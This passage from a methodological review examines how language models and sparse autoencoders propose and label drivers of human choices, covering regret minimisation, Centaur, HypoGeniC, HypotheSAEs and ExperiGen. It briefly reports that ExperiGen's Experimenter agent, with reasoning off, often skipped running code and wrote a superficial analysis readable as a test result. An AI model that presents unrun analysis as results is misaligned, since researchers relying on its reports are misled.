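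This makes it hard to interpret what the model wrote about real people. On the human data, GPT-4.1 counted 6,495 mentions of expected value, 5,210 of risk aversion and 1,676 of loss aversion. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. But the counts measure how often the model mentioned a mechanism, which was a poor guide to the cause in the complexity test. The instructions to GPT-4.1 also gave these three mechanisms as examples of what to look for, which may have inflated their counts.

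### Separating loss aversion from risk aversion

Wang says that testing a claim about loss aversion requires gambles for which loss aversion and general risk aversion predict different choices. The following pair would work. In problem 1, the experimenter gives a participant $20. She can keep it or toss a coin, winning another $12 on heads and losing $10 on tails. In problem 2, she gets nothing in advance. She can take $20 for sure or toss a coin and get $32 on heads or $10 on tails.

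Suppose a risk-averse person values an amount by its square root, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and a loss-averse person counts losses double but is otherwise indifferent to risk. Their valuations would be:

| Theory | Problem 1: toss or keep | Problem 2: toss or take $20 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 21 or 20 | 21 or 20 | Toss in both |
| Risk aversion | 4.41 or 4.47 | 4.41 or 4.47 | Refuse in both |
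| Loss aversion | −4 or 0 | 21 or 20 | Refuse in problem 1, toss in problem 2 |

The −4 is half of 12 minus half of twice 10. The square root is only an example. Both problems lead to the same final amounts, so anyone who judges by final amounts alone must choose the same way in both, however much she dislikes risk.

A researcher would give each participant one of the problems at random. If 65% refused to toss in problem 1 and 40% in problem 2, risk aversion could not account for the difference of 25 points, though it might well account for the other 40 points. Equal refusal rates would count against loss aversion, unless participants did not yet think of the $20 as theirs. A difference could also arise because the word "losing" draws attention to the bad outcome. Testing that would take another comparison, perhaps with eye tracking.

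A researcher could test a language model's explanation by showing the model people's answers to problem 1, then asking it to explain them and predict the answers to problem 2. A model can attribute a refused gamble to "loss aversion" as easily as to "risk aversion", but the two labels imply different predictions. The model might still pass by recalling textbook descriptions of how wording affects choices about gambles, so the researcher should also ask for predictions from a model that has seen no answers.

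### Objections

Many scientists think that prediction should come first. A government that wants to know how many people will join a pension scheme is better served by an accurate opaque model than by an inaccurate theory. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins accurately without modelling how they fold. Psychology now has a candidate for a similarly predictive model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned a language model of the same name on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where they compared them. The cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack, quoted in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind,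 Warts and All*, called it the first model able to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject".

Wang agrees that such models are valuable and objects only when people describe their predictions as explanations. This does not fully answer the objection, because Wang's own tests are also predictions. The two coin problems, for example, test whether a model can predict how a change of wording will alter people's choices. A model that correctly predicted the effect of every such change would have as good a claim to explain those choices as any theory. The useful distinction is between predicting more choices of the same kind, which is all that accuracy on held-out participants shows, and predicting what people will do when someone changes the supposed driver.

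Others see explanation as a form of communication, in which a reason counts as an explanation if it helps the listener understand, challenge or act on a decision. A rejected loan applicant would rather have one or two facts she can dispute than a complete list of causes. Wang accepts reasons of this kind for users, and reserves "decision explanation" for a stronger scientific claim. If anything, this concedes too much, because people who act on an explanation to change an outcome need it to be true. An applicant who spends a year paying off a debt because a model gave it as the reason for her rejection needs the debt to have been the real reason.

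Defenders of language models also point out that people rationalise too. Wang replies that psychologists check people's reports before trusting them, but this does not explain why a human report should ever be worth more than a model's. The reason may be that a person's report can contain information about how that person was deciding. In the think-aloud experiment, participants' spoken thoughts probably did, because they improved the fit to their choices. A language model that has read only the choices can add general knowledge of psychology, but has no further information about that person.

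### Scientific regret minimisation

Wang accepts that language models may help explain decisions in limited settings, for instance by proposing mechanisms for researchers to test. Scientific regret minimisation, one way of organising this work, uses an accurate but opaque predictor to find choices that a theory people can understand mispredicts but could have predicted correctly.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, introduced the method because the obvious way to improve a theory, looking at its biggest misses, works badly on large datasets. Suppose an observed choice rate y is the true rate f(x) plus random noise with variance σ², and the theory predicts g(x). The average squared miss is then

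E[(y − g(x))²] = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] + σ²

The first term on the right is the theory's real error and the second is noise. Among a very large number of items, the theory's biggest misses will mostly be due to noise. Agrawal and colleagues therefore replace y with the prediction of a neural network trained on the whole dataset. Once the network's errors are small enough compared with the noise, the differences between its predictions and the theory's are a better guide to what the theory lacks.

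They tried this on 15 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot save everyone. The theory's biggest error was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 participants let the car kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11.3% to 25.5% chose to kill the humans, so the result was probably noise, and the network's prediction was in line with the similar cases. The theory's biggest disagreements with the network were more useful. They involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally, where the theory's penalties for swerving and for breaking the law outweighed the value it gave to the human. The researchers added a rule favouring humans over animals. This and further revisions raised the theory's accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

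The revisions also suggested that people give criminals less protection than other humans. Agrawal and colleagues tested this in an experiment with preregistered predictions. Participants chose between saving a dog and saving a person, and the researchers varied who the person was. Participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than the other people. Because the researchers changed the description themselves, the result is evidence about what drives the judgments, at least in hypothetical dilemmas, and not only about how well a model fits them.

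### From a two-step strategy to an automated search

The original method needs a huge dataset for every kind of decision. Binz and colleagues avoided this by using Centaur as the predictor, and applied the method to an experiment with fewer than a hundred participants. The participants judged which of two fictitious products was better, based on approvals from four experts who were 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% reliable.

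DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason before answering, read the records and proposed several explanations. The researchers picked one that interested them, a two-step strategy in which people choose the product with more approvals and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as an equation, this strategy fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. The three original strategies were a weighted sum of the approvals, a simple count, and "take-the-best", which follows the most reliable expert who distinguishes between the products.

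The researchers then inspected ten choices that Centaur had predicted much better than the two-step strategy. In these, participants had chosen the product with fewer approvals but the backing of a more reliable expert. Suppose experts 1 and 4 approve product A, while experts 2, 3 and 4 approve product B. The two-step strategy favours B, but a participant who trusts expert 1 may choose A. To allow for this, the researchers replaced the two steps with a weighted average:

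value = σ × (take-the-best score) + (1 − σ) × (number of approvals)

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1, estimated separately for each participant. The take-the-best score counts the four experts' approvals as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A scores 1.125 and B scores 0.875. A scores 2 and B scores 3 on the number of approvals. The average is higher for A when σ is above 0.8.

In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) had another language model, Qwen3-32B, do the inspection and revision. Their program starts from one of the three original strategies and finds the choices for which Centaur's log-likelihood exceeds the strategy's by at least 0.05. It sends these choices and the strategy's code to Qwen3, asks for a better version, and repeats the process five times. They ran the program ten times from each starting strategy. The table shows the fit by AIC,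 a score that is lower when a strategy gives the observed choices higher probability and higher when it has more adjustable parameters, so a lower score is better.

| Model | AIC |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's two-step strategy | 181.7 |
| Weighted average, revised by hand | 71.7 |
| Automated revisions, average | 80.72 |
| Automated revisions, best | 71.73 |
| Centaur | 72.5 |

The readable rules matched the opaque predictor, which is an achievement, but in both studies the researchers scored the revised rules on the same participants whose choices had prompted the revisions. AIC penalises extra parameters but not a long search for a rule, so testing the rules on new participants would be fairer.

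Binz and colleagues conclude from the hand-revised rule that people combine heuristics rather than follow a weighted-additive strategy. The rule's fit cannot establish this, because multiplying out their equation gives a single weighted sum in which the experts' approvals have weights of 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ. Someone who just gives less weight to less reliable experts would therefore make the same choices as someone who blends two heuristics. The weighted-additive strategy in the comparison used the same fixed weights for everybody, so the new rule may have fit better because its weights could differ between people.

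### Disputes over Centaur

Regret minimisation relies on Centaur to show which choices are predictable, so it matters whether Centaur's success is genuine. Namazova and colleagues accept that it predicts well, but question whether it behaves like a person when it makes a whole series of choices by itself. In a game where the option that is usually rewarded changes halfway through, a rule that repeats the player's last choice will predict most moves, because players switch rarely. But when the rule plays alone, it never adapts to the change. In simulations of such a game, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. It also did not explore more, as people do, when it had more choices left. The original team had reported human-like exploration in the same task, so the two sets of simulations conflict.

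Centaur may also take shortcuts. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports tests on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. It still beat the specialised models on all four when the task instructions were removed or replaced with an instruction to always answer "J". When it saw only the sequence of past choices, it beat them on two. But its accuracy fell in all three conditions on all four tasks, so it was using some of the missing information.

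Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, looked for the same shortcut across 27 experiments, using smaller models they had trained on Centaur's data. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. Hiding the content of what participants saw and the feedback they received made the models do worse than chance, even though the format of each trial and the past choices remained. This is good evidence that the shortcut doesn't explain such models' performance in general, though they may still use it in particular tasks.

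Some critics object to treating Centaur as a theory. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that it does only one task, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment. Marcel Binz himself told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind. Oh and Gobet think models of this kind are best used to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and they found that accuracy varied far more on experiments unlike those in the training data.

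Regret minimisation needs only such an estimate, so the objection that Centaur explains nothing need not rule it out. A greater danger is that Centaur may rely on shortcuts. If it predicted a choice from the participant's tendency to repeat her last answer, no rule about expert approvals could properly account for that choice. A language model asked to repair the rule might still find something in the approvals that seemed to fit.

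## How language models propose candidate drivers

A language model can read contrasting examples and describe how they differ, as in HypoGeniC (2024); name features that other software has already found, as in HypotheSAEs (2025); or work as an agent that proposes, tests and revises hypotheses, as in ExperiGen (2026). These methods use the model at different points, so false explanations can arise at different points.

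### Asking what differs: HypoGeniC

The simplest method is to paste labelled examples into a prompt and ask for hypotheses. Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with this. A model may make poor use of many examples in one long prompt, and nothing filters out its bad ideas. Their program, HypoGeniC, therefore starts from a few examples and keeps a bank of hypotheses, which it scores and replaces as it works through the rest:

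1. The model reads ten labelled examples and writes the first hypotheses.
2. For each further example, the program takes the highest-scoring hypotheses and has the model predict the outcome from each one separately. It then updates their scores.
3. If enough of these predictions are wrong, the example goes into a pool of failures. The number required rises over time, so new hypotheses come often at first and rarely later.
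4. When the pool holds ten examples, the model reads them and writes new hypotheses. The program empties the pool and keeps the best hypotheses, old or new, up to the size of the bank (3 or 20 in the experiments).

The score of hypothesis i is

rᵢ = (correct predictions / nᵢ) + α√(log t / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of examples on which the program has tried the hypothesis, t is the number of examples so far, and α is 0.5. The first term is accuracy and the second is a bonus for hypotheses that have had little testing. Suppose the program has gone through 100 pairs. A hypothesis that it tried on all of them, with 62% accuracy, scores 0.62 + 0.11 = 0.73. One that was right in six trials out of ten scores 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94, so the program gives it another chance.

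As a check, Zhou and colleagues invented records of shoe purchases in which customers always bought shoes to match their shirts. All three language models they tried found the rule, but one, Mixtral, sometimes failed to apply it when making predictions and picked a random colour for the sake of "variety". The score therefore measures how well the model predicts with the hypothesis in its prompt, which also depends on the model's other knowledge and whether it applies the hypothesis.

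A vague hypothesis can predict a judgment without explaining it. When Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran HypoGeniC on restaurant reviews in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, one of its most predictive hypotheses was that a low-rated review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which more or less restates the rating it was supposed to explain.

In the invented chatbot comparison, the model would read ten pairs where visitors picked the empathetic reply about six times and the longer reply about seven times. Suppose it proposes both empathy and length. Empathy's accuracy settles near 62% and length's near 70%. Length ranks higher, but empathy still predicts choices better than guessing and could easily stay in the bank.

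The pool of failures can also make a bad hypothesis look good. Both hypotheses are wrong only when a visitor picked a short, neutral reply over a long, empathetic one, which happened in 240 of the 1,000 pairs. Given ten of these, the model might well propose that visitors prefer brief replies. The program first scores a new hypothesis on the ten failures and the ten initial examples. This one would be right about all ten failures and perhaps three of the initial examples, so it would start with an accuracy of 65%, ahead of empathy, although it is right about only 30% of all pairs. More testing would reveal its low accuracy, but a hypothesis proposed near the end of the data may not get more testing. Zhou and colleagues added the initial examples to reduce this bias, which they do. The underlying problem is that many of the failures are noise, as Agrawal and colleagues found with a theory's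 biggest misses.

Zhou and colleagues also report that their bank of hypotheses gives the right answer for 84.1% of headline pairs if the best hypothesis for each pair is picked with hindsight. Their best result without hindsight was 63.7%. They take the higher figure as a sign that the hypotheses are good, but at least one of three coin tosses would give the right answer 87.5% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues think HypoGeniC works because language models can "hallucinate" and combine relevant concepts, and the scoring then picks out the valuable ones. This approach is reasonable, since a bad hypothesis does no harm if the scoring removes it, but the scoring removes only hypotheses that predict badly. They warn that the program may confirm stereotypes when the data seem to support them.

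### Finding features first: HypotheSAEs

A language model can read only a small part of a large dataset at once. Numerical methods can use all of it, but their results are hard to put into words. HypotheSAEs, a method developed by Movva and colleagues, uses numerical methods to find predictive features and then a language model to name them.

It begins with an embedding of each text, in this case a list of 1,536 numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a set of M features, of which only k can be active for any one text. The idea is that a whole dataset may contain thousands of concepts but a single headline contains only a few. The network has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

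z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc))

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a baseline b_pre from the embedding e, then computes a weighted sum of the remaining numbers for each feature, using the weights in W_enc, and adds an offset b_enc. TopK keeps the k largest results and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the embedding from the few features that are left. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise ‖e − ê‖², the squared distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. (Movva and colleagues add a second term to the training objective so that features do not fall permanently out of use.)

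Because the network can use only a few features for each text, it does best when each feature captures something that recurs across many texts. Many features match recognisable concepts, such as protests, cats and direct requests in the case of headlines. Training doesn't use people's choices, so at this point the features describe only how the texts vary.

The next step selects the features that predict the outcome, using a regression with an L1 penalty. It finds the coefficients β that minimise

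(1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Here N is the number of texts, y holds the outcomes, Z is a table with a row for each text and a column for each feature, and ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients and makes many of them exactly zero. For yes-or-no outcomes, a logistic version of the error replaces the first term. For pairs of headlines, the program subtracts the second headline's features from the first's.

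The program adjusts λ until exactly H features remain. A researcher who asks for 20 hypotheses will therefore get 20, even if only five features matter.

This is the first step in which a language model writes anything. GPT-4o reads ten texts in which a selected feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, then names a concept that is present in the first group but not the second. It does this three times for each feature. An annotator model then marks whether each proposed concept appears in 200 other texts, and the program keeps the concept that best matches the feature. On the Upworthy data, two of the resulting hypotheses were that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks and that headlines asking the reader a question directly get fewer.

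Movva and colleagues wait until this step to use the language model mainly because of cost. A small network can compute all the features of a text at once, whereas checking a plain-language hypothesis takes a separate call to a language model for each text. For 200,000 restaurant reviews, they estimate that HypotheSAEs costs about $1 and takes 20 minutes, while HypoGeniC would cost over $500 and take 78 hours.

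The order of the steps also makes it harder to rationalise people's choices, because the model that names a feature is shown which texts activate that feature but not which texts people preferred.

A language model can also propose features without an autoencoder and without seeing the outcomes. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare each text with five random others and propose features that set it apart. Their program then kept the features that, when listed in a prompt, best helped a second language model reconstruct the original texts. In a test on preference data, these features predicted people's preferences about as well as expert-designed features. However, this method misses any feature that GPT-4o doesn't propose.

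With HypotheSAEs, a false explanation is most likely to come from the label that the language model gives a feature. In one test, Movva and colleagues planted a category of Wikipedia articles about roads in the northeastern United States, and the method labelled it as New York State routes. They prove that a label predicts nearly as well as its feature if the two match closely enough, but the model may still choose a label that matches only roughly.

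Suppose the autoencoder in the invented case has one feature for length and another for empathy. The regression will keep length and drop empathy, which is better than a bank that keeps both. But the language model must then name the length feature from ten replies in which that feature is strongly active. In the invented data, 80% of the longer replies are also empathetic, so about eight of the ten examples would be both long and empathetic. The language model could easily write "expresses empathy", and the false driver would return as the label of a feature that measures length.

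If the embedding carried no information about length, the regression would select empathy as the best available substitute. Real embeddings seem to carry some information about length. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the difference between the embeddings of two chatbot replies, using 32 features with about four active per pair. They found that "length-like" features emerge as predictors of people's preferences unless the regression controls for word count, so they included that control. They caution that the features they found may not cause the preferences.

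### The argument for using autoencoders to discover drivers

Researchers had become sceptical of sparse autoencoders by 2025. One large evaluation found that classifiers built on autoencoder features did no better than those built on the language model's own representations across 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Another found that telling a model to mention a concept worked better than turning up the corresponding feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give autoencoders less priority.

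Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that in all these tasks someone had specified the concept beforehand. An autoencoder's version of a text loses some information, so it is at a disadvantage in detecting a given concept. But a researcher who asks what makes people click on headlines cannot specify the concept, because finding it is the aim of the research. An autoencoder provides a list of candidates that is short enough to search and specific enough to be useful. An "unknown" concept in this sense may be a familiar one, such as surprise, that the researcher does not know predicts clicks.

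Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features do less harm in discovery. Once a feature has suggested that surprise might drive clicks, researchers can label the headlines for surprise directly, check whether surprise predicts clicks, and discard the feature.

The distinction is useful and fits the search for drivers well, but checking the label afterwards only catches concepts that fail to predict. The check cannot recover a driver for which the autoencoder never formed a feature, and empathy would pass the check in the invented case. In addition, the main evidence that the approach works for generating hypotheses comes from HypotheSAEs, which the same five researchers developed.

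In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), who developed a rival system, report less favourable results for HypotheSAEs. GPT-4o predicted more accurately with hypotheses from HypotheSAEs than with those from HypoGeniC on only one of ten tasks. That task had by far the largest training set, 40,000 congressional speeches, so HypotheSAEs may need a lot of text to perform well.

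### Proposing, testing and revising: ExperiGen

The rival system, ExperiGen, divides the work between two agents, language models that can take a series of steps and use tools. The Generator proposes hypotheses based on a summary of the dataset with five random examples, a list of the hypotheses accepted so far, and a description of what the other agent can measure. The Experimenter decides how to test each hypothesis. It can run code to count words, compare records and perform statistical tests, and can call an annotator model for features such as emotional tone. It then reports a p-value, the effect size and suggestions for revising the hypothesis.

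An outer loop chooses where to start. Sengupta and colleagues describe the Generator as looking for a hypothesis H that maximises

A(H) = s(H) + N(H, bank)

where s is the plausibility of the hypothesis and N is its novelty compared with those already in the bank. Despite the notation, the program doesn't calculate either quantity. The prompt simply asks for plausible and novel hypotheses, and the model's training determines what it finds plausible. The search therefore starts from explanations that sound right, much as the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments did.

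The novelty instruction partly counteracts this. Without it, the Generator kept rewording the two or three most obvious patterns. The instruction let the Generator build on earlier results. In data on online arguments, for example, after accepting hypotheses that concessions are persuasive and that treating a question as a matter of degree helps, it proposed that both work by widening the range of options the other person sees.

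The inner loop tests and revises each starting hypothesis for up to T rounds. In each round, the Generator reads the previous results and narrows the hypothesis or responds to a possible confounder, and the Experimenter tests the new version. ExperiGen accepts a version only if its p-value is below α/T, where α is the significance threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 and four rounds, the p-value must be below 0.0125. This Bonferroni correction compensates for the extra chances of a lucky result, but only across the rounds within one loop. If ExperiGen ran 30 such loops on data with no real effects, it could still accept one or two hypotheses by luck, and only held-out data would reveal them.

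Sengupta and colleagues ran a control similar to the one suggested earlier, in which a model proposes drivers without seeing the records. When the Generator received only a description of the dataset's columns, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 58.6% on headlines from a different source and from 85.1% to 65.3% on fake hotel reviews. The examples therefore helped a good deal, especially on the reviews, where the model's general knowledge was less useful.

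The Experimenter can also introduce errors. Sengupta and colleagues gave it 20 hypotheses from published studies. With their default model, Qwen3-32B, it correctly tested 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hardest. With the model's reasoning mode off, the figures were 30% and 10%, and the agent rarely ran any code, writing a superficial analysis instead. With OpenAI's o3, they were 90% and 70%. Each figure is based on only a few hypotheses, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. But an analysis written without running a test is particularly misleading, because readers will take it for a test result.

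In the invented case, the Generator might read five pairs and propose empathy. Empathy would easily pass the Experimenter's significance test, and a program that stopped there would accept a false driver. ExperiGen would probably do better, because its Experimenter is instructed to control for obvious confounders, such as text length. Once the Experimenter added word count, the coefficient on empathy would fall to zero, and the Generator could propose length instead.

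The prompt happens to mention the right confounder, which helps. If visitors had instead been responding to whether a reply answered their question, the result would depend on whether either agent identified that confounder. The agents do sometimes identify a less obvious confounder, as when ExperiGen rejected a phrase that HypotheSAEs had accepted as a sign of Republican speakers.

### The first reply in a thread

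ExperiGen can also test features that no single text reveals. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post opinions and award a "delta" to any commenter who changes their mind. After several hypotheses about what commenters wrote, the Generator proposed that early replies are more persuasive. The two agents then took six steps:

1. They compared response times and found that successful replies tended to come sooner.
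2. They grouped replies by response time. The success rate fell steadily, from 18.4% in the first hour to 1.3% after a week.
3. They compared the first reply in each thread with all the others. First replies succeeded 19.9% of the time and later ones 9.5%.
4. They put response time and order in the same regression. Both still predicted success, and order had the larger coefficient.
5. They controlled for 12 measures of the reply's quality, such as length and use of evidence. The coefficient on response time became slightly larger.
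6. They looked only at replies that arrived while the original poster still seemed to be active. The coefficient hardly changed.

HypoGeniC and HypotheSAEs could not have found this by reading the comments, because a comment's text doesn't show how many others came before it. The stockings themselves gave no sign of the position effect either. A researcher could write each comment's rank into its text before running either program, but would then have supplied the hypothesis. The three programs differ in how they can measure the features discussed here:

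| Feature | HypoGeniC | HypotheSAEs | ExperiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a reply | The model estimates it by reading | Indirectly, if the embedding reflects it | Code counts the words |
| Empathy | The model judges it by reading | If the autoencoder forms a feature for it | An annotator model marks it |
| Being the first to reply | Not from the text | Not from the text | Code ranks the timestamps |

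A program that can express more hypotheses can also go wrong in more ways. ExperiGen accepted two hypotheses from the six steps. One was that the first reply has an advantage whatever its timing, which steps 3 and 4 support, at least as a prediction. The other was that replies do best between 30 minutes and two hours after the post, but step 2 had found a steady decline with no best time to reply. Controlling for topic, order and quality might explain the difference, but none of the six steps reports such a test.

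Sengupta and colleagues also explain the advantage of the first reply by saying that posters read early comments more carefully. This is plausible, but the agents had no data on how carefully anyone read.

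## Whether a description measures what it names

A researcher who finds that a numerical feature predicts people's judgments still has to describe what the feature measures, and that description can be wrong even when the prediction is right. Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten labels for each of 20 features that predicted restaurant ratings. For one feature, the best label was about disputes over billing or refunds, and it explained 10% of the variation in ratings in new reviews. The worst label was about a restaurant's attempts to respond to complaints, and it explained only 0.3%.

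Even a good label can lose some of a feature's predictive signal. Dell and Rambachan used 20 autoencoder features to predict people's inflation expectations from their written explanations of inflation. The features recovered 77% of the predictive signal in an earlier team's hand-coding of the same answers, while the features' names recovered 51%. Describing the features in words therefore lost about a third of their signal, though part of the loss may come from replacing a graded feature with a yes-or-no mark.

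A wrong label that still predicts is harder to catch, as with "expresses empathy" for a feature that measures length.

### Precision and recall

Fidelity is how closely a verbal description matches the numerical feature it is meant to describe. It has two parts. Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that also activate the feature. Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also fit the description.

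*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the difference with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit in a neural network is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". In the table, overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

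| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall alone cannot reject "animal", which is too broad, and precision alone cannot reject "dog", which is too narrow. Overlap rejects both. So does F1, a common score that combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

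Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scoring methods. They randomly removed half of a correct label's marks, or added extra ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five methods, including F1, overlap and correlation, passed both tests. Perhaps the most common method, showing people the examples that activate a unit most strongly and asking whether the label fits, failed because it measures only recall.

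### How much predictive power a label must keep

Movva and colleagues' proof that a closely matching label predicts nearly as well as its feature sets a limit on how much the label can lose. The gap here is the size of the validity defined earlier, the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the label or feature. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

label's gap ≥ feature's gap − (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[label absent], Pr[feature off])

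The two gaps can differ only because of texts on which the label and the feature disagree. When recall and precision are high, the label misses few of the feature's texts and adds few others. This limits how much those texts could shift the averages, even if their outcomes were as misleading as possible. The denominator accounts for the effect on the comparison group, and is close to 1 when both the feature and the label are rare.

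Suppose a feature is active in 90 of 1,800 texts, or 5%. People choose 60% of those texts and 30% of the rest, a gap of 0.30. A label fits 80 texts, and the feature is active in 72 of them, so the label's precision is 0.9 and its recall is 0.8. The feature is inactive in 95% of texts and the label does not fit slightly more than 95%, so the error term is 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. The formula therefore guarantees only that the label's gap is at least about 0.30 - 0.21 = 0.09.

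The label's gap will probably be much larger than the guarantee. If people choose the 18 texts the label misses as often as the feature's other texts, and the 8 it wrongly adds as often as ordinary texts, the gap will be 0.27. If they choose all 18 and none of the 8, it will be 0.14. The guarantee is below 0.14 because it has to hold for any choice rates.

Guarantees this loose will often be useless in practice. Of the 15 statistically significant hypotheses that Movva and colleagues found about headlines, 14 had gaps of 0.16 or less. For a gap of 0.16, the formula guarantees nothing unless precision and recall are both above about 0.85. Their experiment on restaurant reviews is better evidence that fidelity matters. The highest-F1 labels for each of the 20 features together explained 76% of the variation in ratings, compared with 61% for the lowest-F1 labels. The higher-F1 label was also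 the better predictor for 17 of the 20 features.

### The annotator check

To measure fidelity, researchers usually give an annotator model the description and a set of items, but not the feature's values. The annotator marks which items fit the description, and the researchers compare its marks with those values. If the description is accurate, a reader should be able to tell from it alone where the feature is active.

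To test each feature's description in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues drew 300 random held-out pairs of chatbot replies on which the feature was active. GPT-5-mini marked each pair +1 if the first reply had more of the described quality, −1 if the second did and 0 if neither did. The researchers kept a description only if its marks correlated significantly with the feature after a Bonferroni correction for the number of features.

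Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) adapted this check in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* to study what makes language models prefer one reply to another. They used 100 held-out pairs with large feature values and a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see how often chance produces an association as strong. Descriptions passed for 18 of their 32 autoencoder features, but for only 4 of 32 features from principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

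| Study | Items | Standard for a label |
|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 100 texts with strong activation, 100 with weak | Highest F1 of three candidates |
| *What's In My Human Feedback?* | 300 random pairs with the feature active | Significant correlation |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | 100 pairs with large feature values | Significant permutation test |

Statistical significance is a low standard here. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a label can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which would account for about 3% of the variation in the feature. Researchers should therefore report the correlation itself. Neither study of paired replies included pairs on which the feature was off, so neither could detect whether a label also fits many such pairs. Wedgwood and colleagues made the task even easier by using only large values, where the described quality should be most obvious.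 Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short description rarely captures a feature completely, and they advise reading examples from across its range.

The HypotheSAEs check can overstate a label's precision on a whole dataset, because half of the check's texts activate the feature strongly and such texts may be rare in the dataset. Suppose a label fits 80% of active texts and 5% of inactive ones. In a sample with 100 of each, its precision is 80 out of 85, or 94%. In 2,000 texts of which 100 are active, it fits 80 active texts and 95 inactive ones, so its precision is 46%. Precision from a balanced sample therefore does not belong in the formula above.

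An annotator can also score well without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a public database of features whose stored snippets are 17 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), with the strongest activation always on the ninth. A model asked to predict where the feature is active could guess the middle. A good control is to give the annotator another feature's description. On ordinary text without this clue, one model scored 0.331 with the right description and 0.013 with another feature's, so it was evidently using the descriptions.

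### When two labels pass

In the invented chatbot comparison, the empathetic reply is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. Suppose an autoencoder feature is +1 when the left-hand reply is longer and −1 when it is shorter, and the annotator never makes a mistake. In 300 pairs, "is longer" matches the feature every time. "Expresses empathy" matches it in about 240 pairs and differs in 60, which gives a correlation of 0.60, so both labels pass the test easily.

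A researcher can choose the label with the higher correlation only if someone has proposed both. A language model asked for three candidates may write three versions of "expresses empathy", and the researcher would then choose the best of those. The 60 disagreements are more informative. The feature favours a long, neutral reply over a short, empathetic one in all of them, so "expresses empathy" is wrong each time. Reading those pairs would probably suggest length to anyone who had not thought of it.

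Some newer checks look for such cases automatically. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes testing whether a description is enough to distinguish texts that activate its feature from texts that activate similar features. A label such as "plural nouns" that is equally true of two features would score about 0.5, no better than guessing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise includes "harder negatives", texts on which the feature is off but a similar one is active. If the autoencoder in the invented case had a separate feature for empathy, short empathetic replies would appear among the harder negatives and show that the label was wrong. Without such a feature, the researcher would have to think of the rival explanation.

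When two labels almost always agree in the data, the researcher can write new texts that separate them, such as long, cold replies and short, warm ones, and compute the feature for each. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that was labeled in a database as responding to web development instructions. Texts written to match that label did not activate it at all, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. This test is good at exposing labels that are too broad, but it can miss labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to pets in general and is labeled "dog", pictures made from that label would still activate it every time.

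Yes-or-no marks also cannot distinguish labels that differ only in which texts they say activate a feature most strongly. A feature might be active whenever a review mentions prices, but most active when the prices are high. The labels "mentions prices, especially high ones" and "mentions prices, especially low ones" would get identical marks. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses artificial features to test for this mistake, pairing each feature's correct description with one that reverses only which active texts are strongest. Annotators have to grade or rank the texts to catch it.

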